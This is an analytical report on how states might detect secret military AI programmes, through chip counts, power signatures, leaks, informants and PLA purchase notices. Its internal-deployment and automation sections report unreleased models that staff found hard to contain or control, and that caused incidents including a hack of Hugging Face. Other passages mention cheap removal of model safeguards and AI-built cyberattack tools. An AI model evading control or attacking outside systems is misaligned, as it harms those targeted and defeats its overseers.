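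Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a very loose one, about a hundred times the size at which satellites begin to miss facilities. A precise count of a rival's chips would be more useful, but the worldwide total is little help in estimating a particular state's chips if most of the uncertainty is about that state. For China, the 1.12 million figure gives an idea of national capacity, but not of how much the armed forces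 can use.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. When Epoch AI had traced more than three quarters of the chips to owners, its public map of data centres included only about 15% of them. Owners also rent out their chips, often under secret terms.

Scher and Thiergart argue that international monitors should concentrate on chips rather than data centres. They estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, which is probably too little to reveal it. More than 80% of data centre power in 2024 went to non-AI work, so inspectors searching for data centres would spend much of their time on irrelevant ones. Tracking each chip from the factory would avoid both problems.

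That system would need cooperation from manufacturers and the states that buy the chips. *The Closing Window* points out that governments may refuse to let anyone track chips in sensitive military data centres, and that even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no others. Without an agreement, outsiders have to rely on company accounts, trade data and intelligence. These may reveal an unusually large purchase, but a state that achieves a breakout with chips it already owns doesn't need to make one.

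### What power use reveals about the work inside

A facility's electricity use can also indicate what its chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips draw roughly 30% less power whenever they pause to exchange results, which happens about once a second. Inference lacks this shared rhythm because the system keeps adding and removing users' requests.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to detect the rhythm of a training run with a meter on a facility's power supply. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the entire run. In their simulations, a simple test for a steady frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm did not drift, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

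Their own detector cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces. It measures how much each frequency stands out in each piece, then finds the strongest path from one piece to the next, penalizing sudden jumps. A training rhythm forms a continuous path, which distinguishes it from the fluctuations of inference. Engineers first used this technique to track submarines and ships by sonar, and physicists later applied it to gravitational waves.

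With this method, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An alarm is therefore about 96 or more times as likely during a large training run as during the inference that an operator has declared. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Those figures come from simulated power data. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference and have not compared it with recordings from a real facility. They also cite Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a much faster probe around the power cables of a real chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. A meter at the edge of a facility measures the combined load of many chips and may not do as well.

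Innocent activities can produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention inference on large batches of stored questions and scientific programs that repeat a calculation about once a second. A chip's power controls can also create a weak rhythm. An inspector could learn to recognise some of these by studying a particular facility, but would need permission.

Access is the larger obstacle. The method requires a meter at the site that the operator cannot tamper with, which a rival's intelligence service normally doesn't have. A satellite that passes overhead occasionally cannot record a one-second cycle. Grid operators might notice it, since they already treat the power swings from large training runs as an engineering problem. But they are usually in the same country as the data centre and have little reason to tell a foreign government.

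Even if a rival could reliably detect training, this would not be evidence of military purpose, because commercial companies train models all the time. An absence of training would not be reassuring either, because armed forces can run a model that someone else trained. Outsiders may not even know who uses a site. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though outsiders know the site's owner and construction history.

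### How quickly a task can shrink below the threshold

The size of the facility needed for a given task falls as methods and chips improve. Suppose that a state needs a 100-megawatt data centre today to train a model for some military task. Satellites should be able to find a building of that size. If better methods reduce the compute needed threefold a year, and the training run takes as long as before, the power needed will fall to 10 megawatts after

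log(100 ÷ 10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

Better chips shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 1.6-fold a year for the improvement in computing per watt, and Omaha's first and third buildings differ by a similar factor. The two improvements multiply, so the power needed falls 3 × 1.6 = 4.8-fold a year, and the task reaches 10 megawatts in about 1.5 years. Epoch AI reports that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. A state that waited for its task to need less power, instead of building a larger site, might therefore reach its goal just as soon, without any construction visible to satellites.

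Newer estimates of progress make the wait even shorter. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a lower rate for chips, though, at about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. At these central rates, the power needed for the task falls 14-fold a year and reaches 10 megawatts in about ten and a half months.

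| Yearly fall in compute needed | Same chips | Chips improve 1.4 times a year | Chips improve 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

The rate of progress in methods and data matters much more than the rate for chips, but it is less certain. Ho considers the evidence poor. His figure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, and a state without access to the same data might not get all of them. The wait would also be longer if many of the gains appear only in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, because the state in this example is moving to a smaller run. To benefit from better chips, the state would have to keep buying them, and those purchases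 might show up in sales records.

A good reply to this calculation is that the frontier moves too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known data centre now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A 100-megawatt task is already well below that. Even if it had been at the frontier at the start, the leading training runs would use about 29 times as many operations after 2.1 years. With threefold yearly progress in methods, each operation would also be about ten times as effective, so the leaders would be ahead by a factor of nearly 300. By then, the state with the small facility would have an old capability that its rivals might have fielded or learned to counter, so it may no longer be a breakout.

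This reply is weaker if progress is fast. At Ho's central rate and with no improvement in chips, the task needs 10 megawatts after a year. The leaders would then be ahead by a factor of about 50, and other states would have had only a year to prepare. Armed forces often take longer than that to buy and introduce a new system, so laboratories could have a capability for more than a year before it first appears on the battlefield.

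The reply also assumes that the rivals are at the frontier. A state might want to use its model against a neighbour that has nothing comparable, and the progress of American or Chinese companies would then do little to protect that neighbour. Some capabilities could also be dangerous no matter how many others have them. *The Closing Window* focuses mainly on these, and argues that any limit on training compute would have to fall over time to keep covering them. If a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a model with such capabilities, compute limits would probably become unworkable.

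## Models kept inside the organisation that built them

An organisation can use a model internally as soon as it is trained. The model can write code, run experiments and search software for security flaws while outsiders still judge the organisation by the last model it released. As long as this internal deployment continues, public test scores understate what the organisation can do.

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by staff attracts none of the user reports, independent tests, press coverage or attention from competitors that products on the market do. The internal version can also be more useful than the public one. Developers often use versions internally that comply with any request, and may let a model edit the company's code or start training runs. Tests of the public version may therefore miss some of what the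 owner can do, even after release. Developers can also keep adjusting an internal model without issuing a new version, so a leaked description may soon be out of date.

### How long models stay internal

Developers rarely publish when their staff began using a model. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. He adds that Anthropic's staff also seem to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before release, and that OpenAI's staff seem to have done the same with GPT-5.5, but he gives no dates for these.

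Six months is a substantial lead. At the average pace Ho and colleagues measured, frontier models improve in that time by about half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But these cases are a poor guide to how long a secret model could stay internal, because they all come from companies that meant to sell the model eventually, and they leave out any model whose owner never mentioned it.

### Claude Mythos

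The case with the clearest date is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. According to the model's technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Early signs during training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access, to make sure the model would not damage its internal systems. In tests, Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

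The public learned of the model 30 days after internal use began. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Its publishing software made files public unless someone changed a setting. Two security researchers found the store, which included a draft blog post that named the model and described it as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The company blamed human error, closed the store to the public and confirmed that it was testing the model. Some customers already had early access.

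Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Before the leak, its regular public risk reports had contained no hint of Mythos, and the most capable model in the latest one was Opus 4.6. Some governments may have known more, because the outside groups that tested Mythos included government organisations, but the card does not date those tests.

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. By late June, it had released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Someone who tests Fable 5 therefore cannot measure the cyber capability available to Anthropic and its partners.

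Anthropic was unsure how much its Mythos model was speeding up its research. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), staff said the model made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic concluded that Mythos fell short of compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. A foreign analyst who learned only that the model existed would have known far less about its effects than Anthropic did.

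In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos as a danger in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen described Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned of serious risks to Chinese infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

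By then, Mythos had been public knowledge for more than five months. Chen's article shows that a rival can see a model as a threat even when its owner restricts it to defensive work. The article reveals little about when Chinese intelligence first heard of the model, because Chen could have relied on Anthropic's publications and had good reason not to mention any earlier source.

### Unreleased models in November 2026

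Eight months after the Mythos leak, the news site Axios reported a wider gap between internal and public models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

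OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company disputed in its reply that such models existed.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and some of them fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. They also give no measurement of the gap. The best public support for their account is the models' own work. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. But a proof is evidence of mathematical ability, and an analyst has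 to guess how well that ability carries over to military problems.

Outsiders learned of Mythos through a mistake and then a publication. They learned of the later models because employees were worried and the models' owners wanted to show results. Satellite images, power records and chip counts played no part in either discovery. A state laboratory would have no product launch to prepare and little reason to publish its best results, and its employees could go to prison for talking to a journalist.

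### Reasons to release a model or keep it

Commercial companies may also come to release less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention, or expected something in between. For example, one researcher predicted that a company would keep its strongest model and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

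The sample is small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some participants through personal contacts, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before Mythos existed. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages.

The most common reason for keeping a model internal, raised in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors. In ten interviews, participants mentioned that chips serving customers cannot also be used for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. In six interviews, participants raised the danger that others would copy or misuse the model. The need for revenue and investment, raised in ten interviews, was a reason to release models. One startup founder argued that companies that must raise billions of dollars a year cannot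 afford to hold a model back.

A defence ministry with its own budget has the same reasons for secrecy but does not need revenue from customers. The programmes that foreign governments would most like to know about would therefore lack the main commercial pressure to release models.

Participants who spoke of internal use generally meant that the company would withhold the model from the public, but not necessarily from government agencies. A company's own government could therefore already be using its unreleased model while foreign rivals had only the public version to study. If the company then gave the armed forces a version to run on their own networks, outsiders would see no change in the products on sale.

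### What developers must disclose

Several laws now cover internal use, but the reports they require go mainly to the developer's home authorities. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, submit quarterly summaries, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December 2025, imposes similar reporting duties and sets a 72-hour limit for incidents, but does not protect whistleblowers.

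Kwon and Casper find several gaps in these laws. Some duties apply only when a company uses a model "extensively", and neither law defines the word. The summaries are confidential and need not include the underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check. Regulators would struggle to discover a model that a company left out.

The rules are less clear in the European Union. Kwon and Casper think the wording of the EU AI Act suggests that it covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use. Pistillo considers the question open, partly because the act has exceptions for scientific research and for work done before a product reaches the market. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should describe how they have used a model, including to build other models, but the detailed report is due only when the model goes on the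 market.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to models but does not require it, and disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. The government would get access up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Had the order existed in February, it would not have required Anthropic to show Mythos to anyone. It also does little about models that a company never plans to release, because the access period is set relative to a release date.

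The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety practices. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

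A rival draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress has rules on automated AI research, but Hashim considers it much weaker overall (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the government would need a court order to block a model. Both bills would override the California and New York laws on frontier AI, so a weak federal law could leave regulators with less information than they have now.

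None of these measures would let foreign governments scrutinise a state's own military programme. The American laws and bills regulate companies, and the EU act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China requires AI services for the public to pass a security review and register before launch, but this rule does not cover a model that only the army uses. If a private company built a model for its own country's armed forces, some reporting duties might still apply, but a foreign government would not receive the confidential reports.

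Foreign governments could learn something from public reports if companies disclosed more. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report, at least every 90 days, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of the company's internal AI use they account for. A sudden shift of compute towards internal models could suggest that AI was taking over more of the research. The sign would be ambiguous, because a company automating its commercial research would report the same shift. Charnock and colleagues would send the most sensitive details only to regulators or trusted third parties, so home governments would gain more from the system than foreign rivals would.

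### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

With so little disclosure, outsiders depend heavily on people who know about a project. Scher compared 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. One reason is that the relevant workforce is only tens of thousands of people. An intelligence agency could track many of them, though it could not track every programmer in a large country.

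Scher suggests that agencies intercept communications, look for unusual hiring or chip rentals in financial records, and interview researchers and people close to them. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a secret project would also produce documents that someone could copy. He would encourage whistleblowers by offering anonymous channels, money, and asylum for them and their families. His model for the payments is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

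Scher's ranking is an informal judgement, and it assumes an international agreement that makes the research illegal. Without one, a scientist working on a military model in their own country may be acting lawfully and even patriotically, and telling a foreign government about it could be treason. Intelligence agencies can still recruit sources, but the legal protection and social pressure that Scher expects to encourage whistleblowers would be weaker or missing.

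Scientists can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American researchers no longer published on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same clue would be much less useful for AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons and researchers often move between employers. If ten specialists stopped publishing, they might have joined a defence laboratory or a startup, and an analyst would need to find out who employed them to tell the difference.

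Some AI researchers may be easier to recruit as sources than weapons scientists were. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, writes that many potential sources have doubts about their work because they fear what AI may do. In the Axios report, such doubts were strong enough that employees of AI companies shared their fears about unreleased models with a journalist, apparently with no foreign agency involved. Mulligan expects that some sources would respond better to a promise of careful AI development than to an appeal to help one country beat another.

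He also sees two problems with what spies would collect. Many intelligence officers know too little about AI to recognise a valuable remark. And people who want money from an intelligence agency can now use AI models to invent technical reports, organisation charts and photographs. A false account of a secret model could look convincing and cost almost nothing to produce. A single human report should therefore count for less than it once did, unless the source has a good record or other evidence supports it.

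American companies are obvious targets for the same methods. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, former officials argued that US counterintelligence had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal AI technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In separate testimony, a former CIA officer told senators about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News's *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. Chinese intelligence may therefore know more about an unreleased American model than the American public does.

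Successful theft also makes the thief's progress harder to detect. A state that steals a method does not have to repeat the research behind it, so it avoids much of the hiring and experimentation that might have revealed the project. The victim's best chance of learning about the transfer is to discover the theft.

### Closed states and smaller teams

One objection to Scher's reliance on human sources is that secrets escape more often from open societies. In the Mythos case, independent security researchers could examine a company's files, a journalist could publish what they found, and the company chose to answer. A closed state could punish the researchers, the journalist and the company. Mulligan expects spying in closed states to become harder, because AI can search camera footage, intercepted conversations and travel records for signs of a secret meeting. Even without these tools, Iraq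 concealed part of a very large weapons programme before 1991.

Documents do sometimes leak from closed states, however. Earlier in 2026, Recorded Future News obtained technical documents that appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Martin mentions them in his report on Chen. We can't tell from one leak how many other sensitive Chinese programmes remain unknown.

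Another reply is that automation will shrink the staff of a secret project, and with it the number of potential informants. A simple calculation shows how smaller teams and tighter control reinforce each other. Suppose that each insider has the same independent chance p of exposing the project in a given year. With n insiders over t years, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

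If each insider has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing a project, a three-year project with 1,000 insiders has about a 95% chance of exposure. Cutting the team to 100 reduces this to 26%, as does keeping 1,000 people but making each ten times less likely to talk. Doing both reduces it to 3%. These rates are invented, and real leaks are not independent, since one scandal can make many people talk at once. But the calculation suggests that human sources could become much less dependable if closed states automate their research.

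Informants have not yet lost most of their value, because people still need to check the research that AI models do, as Epoch AI's test showed. A military programme also needs staff to run its machines, test the results and prepare the model for use. An informant among them might know little about the algorithms and still be able to report that the project exists and who has asked for its results. A smaller team would make informants harder to find, though each might know more about the project as a whole.

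Automation may also create a new way for secrets to leak. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the AI industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A poorly controlled model could similarly attack an outside system and expose a project even if its staff had kept it secret. A military laboratory could reduce that risk by keeping its computers off the internet, but its researchers and models would then lack online tools and current information.

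## Telling military use from civilian use

A leak or a satellite image may show that an organisation has a capable AI model and the chips to run it. Other states would still need to find out whether the model is put to military or civilian use. The difference often lies in details that outsiders cannot see unless armed forces publish them, as they sometimes do.

### Distinguishability and integration

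Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring other states need. They judge it by the technology's physical properties, whether military and civilian versions come from the same development process, how each kind of user deploys them, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version into a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much the monitoring would expose, because an inspector who examines a technology with many uses also learns about uses unrelated to the inspection.

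Warships and biotechnology both have many uses or close civilian relatives, but military use is much easier to identify in ships than in biotechnology. A battleship of the 1920s had large guns, heavy armour and advanced engines that merchant ships lacked, and disguising a warship as a merchant ship made it worse at fighting. The naval powers could therefore rely on their intelligence services to see what the shipyards were building, which allowed them to limit battleships by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without inspections.

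Biotechnology has no such outward features. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, and the plant around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley attributes this partly to ordinary political disputes, such as those over export controls, so the technology is only part of the explanation.

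Even extensive access may not be enough when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had orders to separate general machinery from machinery made for war. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both military and commercial goods, and the inspectors found the distinction hard to apply. One company, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work.

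Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to combine low distinguishability with high integration. Any signs of military purpose would be hidden in a system's code, and states would refuse to show the code because it could reveal so much about their other forces and industries. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. Of those, they put drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970 in the same category, and only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement.

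Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because outsiders can see them but cannot tell whether their users are military or civilian. An inspector checking a single training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its chips and which sites do national security work. Daley adds that better analytical tools can make this problem worse. If a rival can work out a laboratory's schedule from routine compliance reports, the inspected state has a reason to hand over less.

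A finished model resembles biotechnology more than a computing cluster does, and it is in some ways harder to monitor than biotechnology because copying it takes no special equipment.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were flying or planning spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and Soviet officials feared that the American Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Over roughly the same period, military rockets had become easier to tell from civilian ones. Military AI might also become easier to distinguish if armed forces came to rely on models built only for war. For now, China's armed forces are asking for the same general-purpose models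 that businesses use.

### The same model in two organisations

The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) by the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee mainly concerns American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees also examined purchase records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Their findings cover two very different users of the same software, Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The PLA has asked for servers that can run Qwen for a command system.

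Military and civilian users can start from the same files, such as the weights of a Qwen model. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times by April 2026. A website that hosts the files may record where each request came from, but an officer can download them over a home connection, and a whole army can then copy them from one portable drive.

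Users who train the model further on their own data change its weights. A version adapted for war could contain evidence of its purpose, especially if an inspector could also see the training data. From outside, though, it would be one of many customised models. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). The chairmen of the two House committees warn that users can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

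The machines are ordinary too. A weight commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes, or two H100s. Both need some extra memory while running, but either runs comfortably on a single eight-chip server, which a civilian business such as a hotel chain could also own.

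Small models may be enough for narrow military tasks. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a May 2025 request from a PLA research laboratory for sixteen H100s. The laboratory wanted to use a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly one six-hundredth of the power below which satellites may miss a facility. The request shows that one laboratory thought small models were worth trying, but it is weak evidence that they did the job well. A task such as planning a large campaign might need a much stronger model.

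The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is using it. Airbnb told the committees that it ran its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. A military unit can also use the models without an account, a payment or a contract. A foreign intelligence source inside Alibaba, which develops Qwen, might therefore know nothing about the unit's use.

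The military user can also cut the server off from the internet. In May 2026 the PLA sought comments on a project in which four families of models would have to work entirely on an internal network. This removes traffic that a foreign agency might intercept. Banks and hospitals also isolate sensitive systems, so isolation isn't a reliable sign of military use.

Military and civilian use still differ in what people ask the model, which data they give it and what they let it control. All of that happens inside the building, where outsiders can't see it. An inspector with access to the system could learn a lot in an hour, but would also see the secrets that make states refuse inspections.

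Converting a civilian model to offensive use can also be quick. The House chairmen cite an American AI developer's September 2026 finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the chairmen, users can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. They also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese program for penetration testing, powered by a DeepSeek model. Security staff use such programs to attack their own systems and find weaknesses, so the same files could have been on a bank's own computers for a legitimate purpose.

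### What purchase notices show

A purchase notice names the buyer, so it can show military use that the files and servers do not. The House committees cite several PLA notices involving models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. The table pairs each request with a similar civilian activity.

| Date | Models | What the PLA wanted | Similar civilian activity |
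|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network, adaptable for local use | Office assistants in a company |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for development work on a command information system | Software for dispatching ambulances |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on an isolated network | Coding tools |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | Hospital administration |
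| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | Training for a bank's security staff |

The notices show that the PLA was interested in these models and had a range of particular uses in mind. Even when an analyst knows that the user is military, they need further evidence to tell whether the use threatens anyone. A hospital run by the armed forces, for example, is a military customer, but better medical records would add little to China's ability to surprise another country.

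The most worrying entry is the cyber range, a set of computer systems on which people practise attack and defence. Even this entry is ambiguous, because soldiers could use an AI attacker there to rehearse a raid on a foreign power grid or to learn how to protect their own networks. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

It is also unclear how many such projects there are. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice in which a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek, using the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the July 2026 notice. If both notices belong to the same project, the PLA may have spent 16 months without getting what it wanted. If they came from different units, the idea may be spreading. The shared wording fits both explanations, which suggest opposite conclusions about China's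 progress.

The largest study of such documents, *China's Military AI Wish List*, reaches more cautious conclusions than the headlines about them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted AI for tasks such as finding ships and submarines, making deepfakes and coordinating groups of drones. Many contracts were small and due within three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The documents contained no requests for major weapons systems.

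Probasco and colleagues stress that a request does not show whether any supplier built a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. McFaul and Bresnick go further in a later article, writing that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. But they concede that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, and their examples are all requests.

Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because they show that the buyer chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, spread over 1,560 organisations. Pilot projects are a step closer to use, and the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some pilots with DeepSeek and similar models were under way by October 2025. An analyst would still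 need test results or a record of field use to know how well a system works, and armed forces have little reason to publicise either.

Small details in a request can help indicate its purpose. In one document that Probasco and colleagues examined, the PLA sought AI to test the strength of encryption methods, which could simply help protect Chinese networks. But one of the methods was probably MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The PLA would have less reason to test an old Japanese cipher if it only wanted to defend Chinese computers. Probasco and colleagues suggest that it may want to read encrypted material collected years ago.

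Such details are hard to find. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months of postings on a platform that publishes around 25,000 notices a day, which would total about 4.5 million notices over that period. Searching for the names of known models would also miss any notice that describes the same system in general terms.

### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, an AI company, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

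The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have wanted early access to a powerful model for breaking into foreign networks. They might also have been checking the company's own security or buying office software, since the PLA had asked for Zhipu's models for an office network in 2024. Repeated visits from a cyber espionage unit make some kind of working relationship more likely, but they are much weaker evidence that Zhipu has given the unit anything an ordinary user could not download.

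The committees may know more than they published, because their report has a classified annex. But both chairmen want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and a link to military hackers helps their case. Without access to the annex, readers have good reason to take the visits seriously, but not to treat them as proof of joint work on cyberattacks.

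### What military researchers publish

Military researchers also write papers, which can reveal ideas and worries before anyone tries to buy a system. Three days after the House report, the New York Times published an article by Chris Buckley, who had reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the findings in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. China's nuclear strategy depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and the researchers feared that AI would help American forces find and destroy them faster.

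Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their paper is good evidence that some Chinese military researchers take this possibility seriously. But they were judging a rival's capability from outside, so it is weak evidence of what American forces can do. Their view may also differ from that of the commanders who control China's missiles.

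The review also found that China was testing AI to help its own missiles evade defences. Published tests like these come closer to being evidence of a capability, though a system tested in a research paper may be far from a weapon that troops can use.

Papers describing work that researchers have already done are firmer evidence of activity than purchase notices, which only state what someone hopes to obtain. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence. Evidence of this practice, known as distillation, is normally found in the records of the company that owns the stronger model, but here the researchers described it themselves.

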